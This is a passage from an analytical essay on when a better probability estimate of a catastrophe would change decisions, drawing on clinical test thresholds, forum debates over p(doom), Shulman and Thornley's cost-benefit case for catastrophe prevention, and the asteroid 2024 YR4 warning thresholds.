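Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, applied the idea to global catastrophic risks (GCRs) such as asteroid impacts and nuclear war. In his simplified example, a funder can spend $7.5 billion on tracking and deflecting asteroids, or $1.8 trillion on storing a year's food for all of humanity. The food would also help people survive a nuclear war, which he assumes is much more likely than an impact. He treats both the size of the risks and the effect of the measures as uncertain, with each measure removing anywhere from 10% to 90% of the risks it works against. He calculated that perfect information about both would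 be worth $2 billion, or $400 million if he left out nuclear war.

With nuclear war included, the food was the better buy in 80% of Barrett's simulations and the asteroid program in 20%, so research could easily change the choice. Without nuclear war, the asteroid program was the better buy in 99.9%. It is hard to see the $400 million as a gain from choosing better if research would change the choice in only one case in a thousand. Barrett gets that figure because his formula is broader than the usual one. He compares measures by how much risk they remove per dollar, and avoids putting a price on preventing a global catastrophe because published estimates run from $10 billion to infinity. By his formula, research can have value even if the best option stays the same, which the ordinary definition rules out. His totals are therefore a poor guide to whether premise 3 holds.

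### Testing before treatment

Doctors face the same choice whenever they consider ordering a test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, by Pauker and Kassirer, gives two thresholds that depend on the test's reliability and risks and on the treatment's benefits and risks.

As before, let B be the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H the harm of treating a healthy one. Let s be the share of sick patients in whom the test is positive, e the share of healthy patients in whom it is wrongly positive, and T the harm done by the test itself. Compared with doing nothing, treating everyone has an expected benefit of pB − (1 − p)H. Testing everyone and treating those with a positive result has an expected benefit of psB − (1 − p)eH − T. Testing is better than doing nothing when

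p > (eH + T)/(eH + sB),

and better than treating without a test when

p < ((1 − e)H − T)/((1 − e)H + (1 − s)B).

If a treatment's benefit is nine times its harm, a doctor who has no test should treat when the probability of disease is above 10%. Suppose a test gives the right answer for 90% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones, and does a tenth as much harm as needless treatment. The doctor should then withhold treatment when the probability is below about 2%, treat without testing when it is above about 44%, and test in between.

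If a patient's chance of being sick is 1%, below the lower limit, a positive result raises it to only about 8%, and the doctor still shouldn't treat. If the chance is 60%, above the upper limit, a negative result lowers it to about 14%, and the doctor should still treat. In both cases the doctor would learn something about the patient, but nothing that changes what to do. The more harmful a test is, the narrower the range of probabilities in which it is worth doing. If this test did more than 72% as much harm as needless treatment, it would not be worth doing at any probability.

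Mungan argues in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that these thresholds lead doctors to test too little. The formulas assume that a test result is either positive or negative, with fixed error rates, but many tests give a reading on a scale. For the patient with a 60% chance of disease, an ordinary negative result isn't enough to withhold treatment, but an exceptionally low reading might be. Similarly, research on a larger risk may seem useless when its result is reduced to "high" or "low", but it could be worth doing if it might produce unusually strong evidence.

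Chappell's call for urgent investigation at a 1% chance of far-superhuman AI resembles a doctor's decision to order a test. Investigating the size of the risk makes sense only if the answer could change what people do next. So it is inconsistent to say both that a better estimate would change nothing and that governments urgently need research to produce one. But someone who rejects research into the size of the risk can still want research into how to reduce it.

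### Any figure from 1% to 99%

*Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* (2022), a post by the pseudonymous writer harsimony on the discussion forum LessWrong, makes an unusually strong claim for premise 3. In it, harsimony puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at plausibly above 1%, and the chances from nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers below that. On those estimates, AI is the most important of these risks whether its probability is 1% or 99%. In harsimony's view, strategy wouldn't change much either, because people working on the problem need to try as many things as possible, and quickly. To test this, readers are challenged to name a project they would fund if p(doom) were over 90% but not if it were under 10%, or the reverse.

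Carl Shulman, who works on prioritizing among such risks, replied that his experience was the opposite. He would rather have robust and widely credible probabilities than billions of dollars for reducing the risk. He said they are critical to setting budgets across different causes, and even more so to working out whether some interventions do good or harm. The probabilities also affect how long companies delay a release for safety testing and how much accident risk they accept.

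The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* argues that an action which reduces a risk without any downside is good however large or small the risk is, which supports harsimony's view. In *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks*, Baum (2019) gives the example of turning off the light when leaving a room. This very slightly reduces the risk from global warming, saves money and takes almost no effort, so nobody needs a risk analysis first. Baum thinks numbers matter more when causes compete for money and attention, or when a measure involves a real sacrifice. He counts restrictions on AI among such measures because they could deprive people of its benefits, perhaps including protection against other catastrophes.

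Whether a more precise probability would change a budget is harder to judge, because it depends on who is spending. A project that would remove 1% of the risk of the $10 trillion disaster is worth up to $1 billion if the probability is 1%, and up to $50 billion if it is 50%. A government able to spend such sums needs to know which probability is closer to the truth. Models that set spending by the level of risk formalize this. A small foundation might find more worthwhile projects than it can afford even at 1%, in which case it would spend its whole budget at either probability, as harsimony proposes to do.

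Even a small foundation has to choose among projects, and here Shulman had a good answer to the challenge. He quoted Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, on how strategy should depend on how hard it will be to make AI safe. If it will be very hard, Karnofsky would fund efforts to persuade people of this and push for coordination. If not, he would consider speeding up AI development in the countries and companies most likely to act wisely. A funder who chose the wrong strategy could make matters worse.

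Speeding up a country's AI program could do more good than harm or the reverse, depending on how likely the country is to cause extinction by accident. Suppose faster work would halve a 10% chance that a hostile rival comes to dominate the world, which the country considers half as bad as extinction. That is equivalent to removing 2.5 percentage points of extinction risk. Suppose it would also increase the accident risk by a quarter of its current level. If that risk is 4%, speeding up adds one point and does more good than harm, but if it is 40%, speeding up adds ten points and does four times as much harm as good. The decision changes at an accident risk of 10%, well inside harsimony's range.

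Harsimony answered that even a 1% chance of extinction would, in an ideal world, be enough to make everyone involved proceed very carefully, so nobody would need to narrow the range. But sensible people disagree about how much risk to accept. *Quick polls on AGI doom* asked for the lowest p(doom) at which developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be unacceptable, and one respondent answered 80%. Elmore thinks 5% is ample reason to seek a pause. If both agreed that the risk was 30%, they would still disagree about whether to go ahead, but the respondent would come to oppose development on learning that the risk was 90%.

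Shulman did not say where any of these thresholds lie. *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?*, a later forum post, complains about this. Its writer wanted statements such as "race below 2%, never race above 10%, and treat racing as a last resort in between" (the numbers are made up for illustration). The writer also noted that Carlsmith had raised his estimate from about 5% to more than 10%, and couldn't tell whether this changed any of Carlsmith's recommendations. That is some evidence for harsimony's view, though Carlsmith was describing a danger and did not have a budget to divide.

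In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from losing control of AGI at 15%, assuming somebody developed AGI by 2070. It offered $500,000 for a published analysis that moved this estimate down to 7% or up to 35%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75%. It said better answers could stop it from wasting hundreds of millions of dollars. This directly applies the value of information, since the largest prizes were only for analyses that shifted the estimate far enough to matter.

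The offer supports Shulman, because all of these figures lie between 1% and 99%. But it is weaker evidence than it looks. The Future Fund chose large shifts partly because they would be easier to recognize, and it didn't specify which grants it would make at 7% or 35%. FTX went bankrupt and the team resigned before the contest closed, so nobody learned which grants those would have been.

Open Philanthropy also ran a contest for challenges to its views on AI, with first prizes of $50,000, and recommended $6.3 million in grants over three years to the Forecasting Research Institute. These sums are far smaller than the billions Shulman mentioned, but they could buy only arguments and forecasts, while he was talking about probabilities robust enough for nearly everyone to believe. Much of the value of such probabilities would come from changing what other people do, including companies that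 now go ahead despite a risk they admit is large. A researcher who would do the same work whether the risk was 10% or 50% could still have good reason to want the rest of the world to know which is right.

### How large the risk is and how far it can fall

Another commenter pointed out that the largest risk isn't necessarily the best one to work on, because how much the work would help also matters. Harsimony agreed, and argued that cutting a risk from 10% to 1% is worth as much as cutting it from 99% to 90%. This is right, because both cuts raise the chance of survival by nine percentage points and so prevent the same expected loss. But harsimony's reason was that each cut makes the expected value of the future ten times greater, which is true only of the second. It raises the chance of survival from 1% to 10%, while the first raises it from 90% to 99%, an improvement of a tenth.

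Usually, though, people don't know how many percentage points a project would take off a risk and can only guess at the fraction it would remove, such as a tenth. The starting probability then matters, because a tenth of a 90% risk is nine percentage points, while a tenth of a 1% risk is a tenth of a point.

Learning what fraction of the risk a measure removes can be valuable even when a better estimate of the risk is not. Suppose the government knows that the probability of the $10 trillion disaster is 25%, but the severe measure is equally likely to remove 80% of the risk or only 20%. On average it removes half, as before, so the government should choose the mild measure, with an expected cost of $2,010 billion. If it learned that the severe measure removes 80%, it would switch and cut the expected cost to $1,500 billion. A 50% chance of saving $510 billion makes a trial of the severe measure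 worth up to $255 billion. If the probability of disaster were 5%, the trial would be worth nothing, because the severe measure costs $1 trillion and the expected loss without any measure is only $500 billion.

One commenter on harsimony's post compared humanity to the driver of a car with failed brakes, rolling towards a cliff. The exact chance of dying in the fall doesn't affect what the driver should do, as long as it is large enough to worry about, but the time left matters a great deal because the driver can try different things with ten days than with one minute. Harsimony did not know of any work that estimated how much different projects would reduce p(doom), and wanted to read some.

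## What ordinary government cost-benefit rules imply

Shulman later made a rough estimate of this kind for a whole package of projects, in a paper with the philosopher Elliott Thornley. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* applies *cost-benefit analysis* to nuclear war, pandemics and AI. This method, which the United States government already uses for roads and air pollution, compares the costs of a policy with its expected benefits in one unit, usually money. It is the most formal version of the common-sense policy test. It uses the government's published figure for how much to pay to prevent a death, so nobody has to guess what a sensible government would pay.

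### The value of a statistical life

Suppose a crash barrier would lower the risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000 for each of 10,000 drivers, preventing one death on average. If each driver would pay $1,180 for it, together they would pay $11.8 million. That sum is the *value of a statistical life*, the amount a government uses for preventing one expected death. It reflects what people would pay for small reductions in risk, not what any particular person would accept in exchange for dying.

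Economists find out what people would pay by asking them or by watching what they do. American agencies mostly compare wages in dangerous and safe jobs, while European ones tend to use surveys. The US Department of Transportation keeps an updated table in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). The value of a statistical life in that table rises from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025, because prices and incomes have grown. Shulman and Thornley use the 2021 figures: a main value of $11.8 million and an uncertainty range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

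Agencies also discount benefits that arrive later. At 7% a year, the highest rate in the federal guidance, a dollar of benefit in ten years counts as 51 cents today.

### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. None has happened, so they rely on near misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, on statistical models and mostly on other people's published estimates. Their main source is the philosopher Toby Ord. In *The Precipice*, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics. Elsewhere he put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%. The chance of escaping all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one. Spread evenly over the century, that is 1.85% per decade.

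The world will have fewer than nine billion people until 2035, so a catastrophe that kills at least five billion would kill at least five in nine. On these figures, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car crash.

The package they propose against these dangers would cost about $320 billion over a decade.

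| Measures | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pandemic preparedness, including prototype vaccines and better protective equipment | $176.4 billion |
| A network that checks waterways and wastewater for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| A stronger Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war | Up to $10 billion |
| AI safety research and governance | Up to $10 billion |

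Shulman and Thornley round the total up to $400 billion and assume that the package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They then calculate the benefit in four steps.

1. Each American's risk of death falls by five-ninths of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
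4. Discounted at 7% for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion.

The benefit is about 1.6 times the cost. Roughly 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today, so the package is worth its cost even if only their benefits are counted.

Most of these choices are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley use the lowest value per life and the highest discount rate, assume all the costs come at the start and all the benefits at the end, and ignore smaller disasters and foreign lives. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the cut in risk. If the cut is that large, each life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%, the benefit is $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

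### With a tenth of the risk

The four steps use only the drop in risk, not the 17%. Shulman and Thornley say their estimates of the risk need not be perfectly accurate, since it is often enough for the risk to be above some low value. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points from 1.85% removes about one-eighteenth of it. But if the true risk were a tenth as large and the package still removed the same fraction, the cut would be only 0.01 percentage points and the benefit would be $65 billion, far less than the cost.

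The table gives the benefit for each dollar of cost at both levels of risk, assuming the package removes the same fraction each time.

| Cut in risk at 1.85% per decade | Value per life and discount rate | Benefit per dollar at 1.85% | Benefit per dollar at 0.185% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | $7 million, 7% | $1.60 | $0.16 |
| 0.1 points | $11.8 million, 3% | $4.00 | $0.40 |
| 0.5 points | $7 million, 7% | $8.10 | $0.81 |
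| 0.5 points | $11.8 million, 3% | $20.10 | $2.01 |

If the risk is ten times lower, the conclusion holds only under the most favorable assumptions. By the break-even rule, the package's action threshold is about 1.1% per decade under the first row's assumptions and 0.09% under the last row's. Someone who accepts the first row's assumptions and thinks the risk might be 0.5% has good reason to want a better estimate.

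Most of the package can also be defended without forecasting an unprecedented event. One published estimate is that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth 0.2% of that, or $32 billion a year, and the pandemic measures cost about $30 billion. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so this reduction means preventing one in five. The benefit only slightly exceeds the cost, but the $16 trillion estimate assumed 625,000 American deaths, and the confirmed total has since passed 1.2 million.

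The $10 billion for AI has a much lower threshold than the package as a whole. On the cautious values, its benefits cover its cost if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.0015 percentage points, or about 1 in 65,000. Ord's figure implies a risk from AI of about 1% per decade, so the spending would have to remove about 1/700 of that risk. If the risk were ten times lower, it would have to remove about 1/70. A more precise probability of disaster would probably not change whether research on this scale is worth funding.

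### Why future generations are left out

Many people who want to prevent extinction are longtermists, meaning they are particularly concerned with humanity's distant future. Their best-known argument is that extinction would prevent an enormous number of people from living good lives. Shulman and Thornley leave this argument out because many citizens don't believe it is a great moral loss if future people never exist, and because the argument would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for tiny reductions in risk.

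Suppose, for illustration, that extinction would prevent a trillion future lives and that a government valued each of them at $7 million. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would then save a million lives on average, worth $7 trillion, about what the US federal government spends in a year. A government that reasoned this way could end up cutting pensions and medical care to build sealed underground colonies, whose residents would train to restart civilization. Shulman and Thornley call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt and sustain it.

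They also think that leaving the argument out would do little harm to future generations. The most effective measures against extinction mostly pass the ordinary test already, and each further measure reduces the risk by less. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of ending civilization, so the overall risk is 1%. Safer laboratory research would halve the first chance, and a monitoring network would halve the second. Whichever is adopted first reduces the overall risk by half a percentage point, and the other then reduces it by only a quarter of a point.

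The ordinary test would not fund a refuge where a few thousand people could survive and rebuild, because it would save hardly anyone now alive, even though it might save humanity. To allow for this, Shulman and Thornley would count citizens' *altruistic willingness to pay*, the amount people would give to uphold their moral commitments. There are precedents, such as the US Department of Justice counting what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If, for illustration, Americans would give an average of $5 a year for the long-term future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Concern for future generations could then enter the calculation at the weight citizens give it, and longtermists who want it to count for more would first have to persuade people.

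### Ord's reply

Ord, whose estimates the calculation uses, denied in an online reply to a draft that longtermism has to overshoot. He argued that many moral views treat extinction as especially bad without counting trillions of future lives. People might feel bound, for instance, not to be the generation that breaks a chain of 10,000 generations. Even someone who thinks everyone matters equally, whenever they live, can accept limits on what a government may force people to give up for others, as most people who think foreigners matter as much as their neighbors already do. Ord pointed to his own advice in *The Precipice* to aim eventually to spend 1% of world output, and said that $400 billion was similar, at about 2% of a year's American output.

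The authors answered that they had meant only the best-known argument, and that the others give a government too little guidance. An official can't use those others to work out how much a measure must lower the risk per billion dollars to be worth funding. The authors also pointed out that their $400 billion would cover ten years. That is about 0.2% of output a year, a fifth of the share Ord recommends, so the two budgets are less alike than he thought.

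Ord is right that a moral view can include limits on sacrifice but, as the paper argues, a limit without a number can't set a budget. The paper bases its own number on what citizens are willing to pay. That is also a moral choice about whose preferences count, though it has the practical advantage that governments already accept it.

The other disagreement was about persuasion. Ord thought that cost-benefit analysis has some influence on civil servants but little on politicians or voters, many of whom find it boring or repellent. He argued that appeals to future generations can be popular, and that people admire leaders who see a moral need before the public does, as some leaders did over slavery. The reply was that the paper proposed a standard for which measures to fund, and that people could use any honest argument to get those measures adopted. Ord said that on this reading their views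 were close.

Ord and the authors still disagreed over the word "unacceptable". Ord preferred "infeasible" because he saw nothing undemocratic in asking a government to spend more than citizens' own interests would justify. The authors thought there would be something wrong, as well as impractical, in going far beyond what citizens would willingly pay. They agreed that this applies only to large burdens, not to every small safety rule that costs more than it is worth.

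### How much the measures would lower the risk

The assumed cut in risk has the least evidence behind it. Shulman and Thornley claim that, across a huge set of imagined worlds that match what we know of ours, the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one world in 1,000, which they call a low bar. But on their figures a catastrophe happens in only about 18 of every 1,000 worlds, so the package has to prevent about one in 18 catastrophes. With their preferred cut of 0.5 percentage points, it has to prevent more than one in four.

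The way the money is divided makes this harder. About $300 billion of the $320 billion goes to pandemics, but Ord's 3% per century is only about 0.3% per decade. The pandemic measures would have to prevent a third of these catastrophes to cut risk by 0.1 points on their own. Preventing all of them would cut it by about 0.3 points, and the $20 billion for AI and nuclear war would have to supply the other 0.2 points of the larger cut. Shulman and Thornley note that Ord's 3% omits pandemics that kill billions of people but leave humanity able to recover, so there may be more pandemic risk to remove. They also concede that experts disagree about what the nuclear measures would achieve.

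Ord objected that a government doesn't have to fund the whole package. If the average dollar only just passes the test, the less effective parts probably fail it, and a careful government would fund only the better ones. One writer, replying to the forum post *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, guesses that further donations to reduce existential risk achieve 10 to 100 times less per dollar than the first billion. Ord added that the United Kingdom has a fifth as many people as the United States and uses a value per life about a fifth as large, so its benefit would be about 25 times smaller, which would reduce even the ratio of 20 to 0.8. The authors published their less cautious ratios partly in response to these criticisms and suggested that countries could share the cost.

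A measure that passes the government's test also isn't necessarily the cheapest way to save lives. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves five million lives worldwide on average, so the package costs $80,000 per life. The same reply to the forum post implies that the best global health charities save a life for about $3,000. A donor who cares equally about everyone alive today but not about future people would do better to give to those charities, unless the package works far better than the cautious estimate.

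Ord also worried that officials usually dislike basing a large budget on such speculative estimates. The paper's reply is that a speculative but unbiased estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. That is a fair answer if the estimate is unbiased, but people who propose a package may easily overestimate what it will achieve.

Officials can be much stricter about uncertainty than this. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a money value on the deaths and illnesses that its rules on fine particles and ozone prevent. It considered its past valuations too uncertain, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). W. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method more than four decades ago, told Carrier Management (2026) that valuing saved lives at zero was "unprecedented". The agency's administrator,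 Lee Zeldin, replied that it would still consider lives saved when setting limits. In any case, the Clean Air Act directs the agency to set standards without weighing industry's costs against the money value of health, according to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026).

Leaving a benefit out of the total until its size is certain amounts to counting it as zero, which is usually a worse estimate than the uncertain one. Still, scientists have studied deaths from soot for decades, while nobody has ever observed a global catastrophe. A government that finds the evidence on soot too uncertain to put a dollar value on reducing it will not accept a 0.1 percentage point cut in catastrophe risk estimated from imagined scenarios.

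Governments also change the discount rate. The Biden administration lowered it to 2% in 2023, and President Trump ordered a return to the earlier guidance, which used rates of 3% and 7%, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. At 2%, the cautious benefit of the package would be $1.04 trillion instead of $646 billion.

### From small personal risks to everyone's death

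The value of a statistical life is estimated from the choices people make about small risks to their own lives. A driver who pays for an airbag expects her children, friends and country to carry on if she dies, but a global catastrophe might destroy them too. The calculation counts each death separately and adds nothing for this further loss, which suggests that it undervalues prevention. Shulman and Thornley propose raising the value further because of how people would die. The EPA and the UK Treasury have both recommended a higher value for deaths from cancer than for deaths from accidents, since cancer is usually a worse way to die, and starving in a nuclear winter also seems worse than dying in an accident.

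The size of the risk also matters, though not much for this package. Each American would pay about $1,200 over the decade to lower their chance of death by 1 in 1,800. That is a reduction of about 1 in 18,000 a year, close to the risks of around 1 in 10,000 that economists use to estimate the value of a statistical life.

The method gives absurd results for much larger cuts in risk. Suppose a pause on AI would lower everyone's risk of death from 20% to 2%. At $11.8 million per life, the pause would be worth $2.1 million to each American, or about $700 trillion in total. Americans could not pay that much, because it is several times the value of everything they own.

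If a company creates the risk, a government could instead ask how much people would have to be paid to accept it. That amount isn't limited by what they own. Many people would refuse an extra 18% chance of dying for $2.1 million, and some would refuse it for any sum.

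## How the thresholds set for other hazards compare

For many familiar dangers, governments have published the probability they consider too high. They rarely ask people to name such a sum. Supporters of the threshold argument often cite these official limits because they are better evidence of what a sensible government would do than anyone's guess.

Some writers use these thresholds to argue for consistency. They say that if we act on a familiar hazard at some probability, we should act on an equally grave unfamiliar one at the same probability, unless the two differ in a way that matters. Being new is not enough of a difference. Zamalloa-Chion (2025), in *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk*, lists official limits for buildings, aircraft, reactors and much else, and concludes that many people are too comfortable with probabilities of human extinction far above the limits that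 protect individual lives.

Two hazards with the same probability and severity can still differ in what people gain by accepting the risk, as with a flight and an operation. They can also differ in whether the danger exists yet.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

In February 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 about a 3% chance of hitting Earth. That is roughly the probability many people give for AI, so the case shows how governments respond to a grave danger at that level. A telescope in Chile had detected the asteroid on 27 December 2024, and automated systems soon identified a possible impact on 22 December 2032. It was probably 40 to 90 meters wide and could cause blast damage up to 50 kilometers away, according to IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025). The possible impact sites lay along a line from the eastern Pacific through Africa to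 South Asia.

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) links observatories that track asteroids, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together the space agencies that might deflect one. Both exist because of United Nations recommendations. In 2017 they agreed on thresholds for when each response should begin, and published them in IAWN and SMPAG's *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network* (2017).

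| Response | Probability of impact | Size | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a warning | Over 1% | Over 10 meters | No limit |
| Start planning possible space missions | Over 1% | Over 50 meters | Within 50 years |
| Start planning on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 meters | Within 20 years |

Nobody calculated these figures with a break-even rule. IAWN and SMPAG call 1% a compromise between being too alarmist and warning too late, and say that people can understand it. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* describes the thresholds as deliberately simple.

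These thresholds still fit the idea that each response has its own action threshold. Planning a space mission starts at 1% because a mission takes many years to prepare. Planning on the ground can wait until 10%, when astronomers have a better idea of where the asteroid would fall. The table gives no threshold for launching a spacecraft or evacuating a city.

In 2025 the estimated probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth rose for three weeks, then fell sharply within days. The figures below come from IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025), SMPAG's statements and NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025).

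| Date in 2025 | Chance of hitting Earth | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 1.2% | The estimate crosses the warning threshold |
| 29 January | 1.3% | IAWN issues a formal warning |
| 31 January | 1.3% | SMPAG meets and decides it is too early to act |
| 5 February | 1.6% | SMPAG meets again and decides it is premature to recommend missions |
| 18 February | 3.1% | The estimate reaches its peak |
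| 19 February | 1.5% | A night of new observations halves it |
| 20 February | 0.28% | Further observations cut it again |
| 24 February | 0.004% | IAWN issues an all-clear |

The warning was IAWN's first, and the UN's space office passed it to national delegations. IAWN's *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee* (2025) records that the committee would send another notice if the probability rose above 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid became too faint to see in April.

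Meanwhile, astronomers remeasured old images of the asteroid and searched archives for earlier ones, as Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026) describe in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*. As the asteroid faded, they moved from telescopes about two meters across to some of the largest in the world. They coordinated their bookings to avoid duplicating work, but made sure more than one observatory checked each result. Others applied for time on the James Webb Space Telescope.

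All this cost far less than a spacecraft and gathered the information needed to decide whether to send one. When IAWN issued its warning, it expected that by April the probability might rise to a few tens of percent but would more likely fall below 1%. The possible impact was almost eight years away, so waiting a few weeks to find out lost very little. Planners had rehearsed a similar choice with an imaginary asteroid. For a 1% chance of impact, *Planetary Defense Conference Exercise 2017* advised using every means of getting better information, but not starting real preparations for a mission.

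Premise 3 of the threshold argument, that a more precise estimate would not change the response, therefore held for using the telescopes but not for a deflection mission. This asteroid is an example of governments acting at 1%, but their action was mostly to check whether the 1% was right.

### Why the estimate rose before it fell

ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes the rise and fall in the chance of impact as a familiar pattern. Suppose an asteroid will pass somewhere along a line a million kilometers long, with every point equally likely. Earth is about 12,700 kilometers wide, so it takes up 1.3% of the line. If new observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometers and Earth is still on it, the chance of impact rises to 3.2%. Another night of observations may then shorten the line so that it no longer includes Earth, and the chance drops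 to zero.

The rise was not a reason to expect a further rise. If 1.3% was a fair estimate in late January, there was at most a 42% chance that the figure would ever reach 3.1%. The estimate for an asteroid that will hit must pass 3.1% on its way to 100%, but only 3.1% of the asteroids that reach that figure hit. Since 42% of 3.1% is 1.3%, a higher chance of reaching 3.1% would imply a chance of impact above 1.3%.

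An impact with the Moon remained possible for another year. The chance was 1.7% in late February 2025 and later rose to 4.3%, according to NASA (2026). In February 2026 the Webb telescope observed the asteroid again, when it was far too faint for any telescope on the ground. From those images, de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) calculated that the asteroid would miss the Moon's center by about 22,900 kilometers, and they ruled out any impact with Earth for the next hundred years (*JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*). The latest size estimate is about 61 meters, above the 50-meter threshold for mission planning (Farnocchia, 2026, *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*).

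### Limits on what people may build

Officials apply far stricter thresholds to things that people want to build or operate. Zamalloa-Chion collected the American limits below, among others, from official documents.

| Hazard | Limit | Unit of time | People exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to a nuclear reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 | One reactor, one year | People near the plant, if radiation escapes |
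| Large release of radiation | 1 in 100,000 | One reactor, one year | People near the plant |
| A failure that would normally destroy an airliner | 1 in 1 billion | One flight hour | Everyone on board |
| Cancer from a plant's air pollution | 1 in 10,000 | A lifetime | A person living near the plant |
| Cancer from a plant's air pollution | 1 in 1 million | A lifetime | The general public |

Comparing any of these limits with a p(doom) requires converting the units. Ord's 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century is about 1 in 950 per year if the risk is spread evenly. That is roughly ten times the limit for core damage and a hundred times the limit for a large release of radiation. Per hour, it is about 120 times the aircraft limit. Extinction would also kill far more people than any of these accidents.

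The same comparison gives the opposite result for someone who thinks the risk is much lower. The forum commenter's guess of a 1 in 10 million risk of extinction per decade works out to 1 in 100 million per year, a thousandth of the limit for a large release. Official limits can support the claim that some threshold exists, but they don't help decide whether AI is above it.

The total risk also depends on how much of an activity people carry out. The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette (1985) gives an example from nuclear power in *Risk Evaluation and the Probability-Threshold Position*. The American industry generally accepted an estimate that a reactor's core would melt once in 17,000 years of operation. At that rate, if 150 reactors each run for 30 years, the chance that at least one core melts is about 1 in 4. A risk limit for each AI model would likewise fail to limit the total risk.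 If companies released 200 models, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 18%.

### Judging a risk by its probability alone

Shrader-Frechette argued mainly against the view that society may ignore any risk below a certain probability, which is one form of de minimis reasoning. She calls it implausible that probability or magnitude alone could make a risk negligible. People also need to know other things, such as what they gain by accepting the risk.

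She criticizes the US government's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 for this reason. The study denied deciding how much nuclear risk society should accept, but it repeatedly used words such as "negligible" and "acceptable" while comparing risks only by their probabilities. The Environmental Protection Agency had warned that an average reader would probably take the comparison as a judgment that the risk was acceptable.

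Shrader-Frechette prefers an earlier proposal by David Okrent and Chris Whipple, which set a different limit for each of three kinds of technology. An essential technology could expose a person to a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, a merely beneficial one to 1 in 100,000, and a peripheral one to 1 in a million. She thinks this is much easier to defend because it takes some account of why people might accept a particular risk.

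Her criticism also applies to the freak-out threshold, since a probability of 5% can't show by itself that a particular response is justified.

### Building a danger and facing one

An airliner's systems must meet a limit of one in a billion, while a 3% chance of an asteroid strike led to little more than booking telescope time. These responses are consistent because regulators and astronomers had different decisions to make.

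A regulator who refuses to let a company build a dangerous machine removes all the risk from that machine, but people lose whatever benefit it would have brought. If safer aircraft can carry the same passengers, people lose little when the regulator refuses a dangerous one, so the probability threshold for refusing is very low. The regulator can also make the company prove its case first, because the machine endangers nobody until it is built.

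The probability threshold for deflecting an asteroid is much higher than the threshold for refusing a hazard that people would create. An asteroid is already on its way, so doing nothing leaves the danger in place, but a deflection mission is expensive and may fail. No government would let an energy company run a machine with a 3% chance of exploding as violently as asteroid 2024 YR4 would on impact, however useful the electricity.

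Both kinds of threshold can apply to buildings. American standards aim for a chance of about 3 in 100,000 per year that an ordinary new building suffers even a limited, gradual failure. In 1978 the engineer responsible for Citicorp Center, a recently finished New York skyscraper, calculated that it had a 1 in 16 chance of collapsing each year, about 2,000 times the target for a new building. Workers spent weeks welding steel plates over its joints at night, and the owners did not need to know whether the risk was really 1 in 16 or 1 in 50 before the work began.

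People who treat advanced AI as a proposed machine will apply the strict limits set for things we choose to build. Those who expect somebody to build it regardless will treat it more like the asteroid. Which comparison fits depends on who is deciding. A company choosing whether to train a model is proposing to create a danger, and so are governments that could together stop every developer but choose not to. A single government with no power over foreign developers faces a danger that may arrive anyway, so a strict limit on its own companies might remove only a small part of the risk.

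### Compton's three in a million

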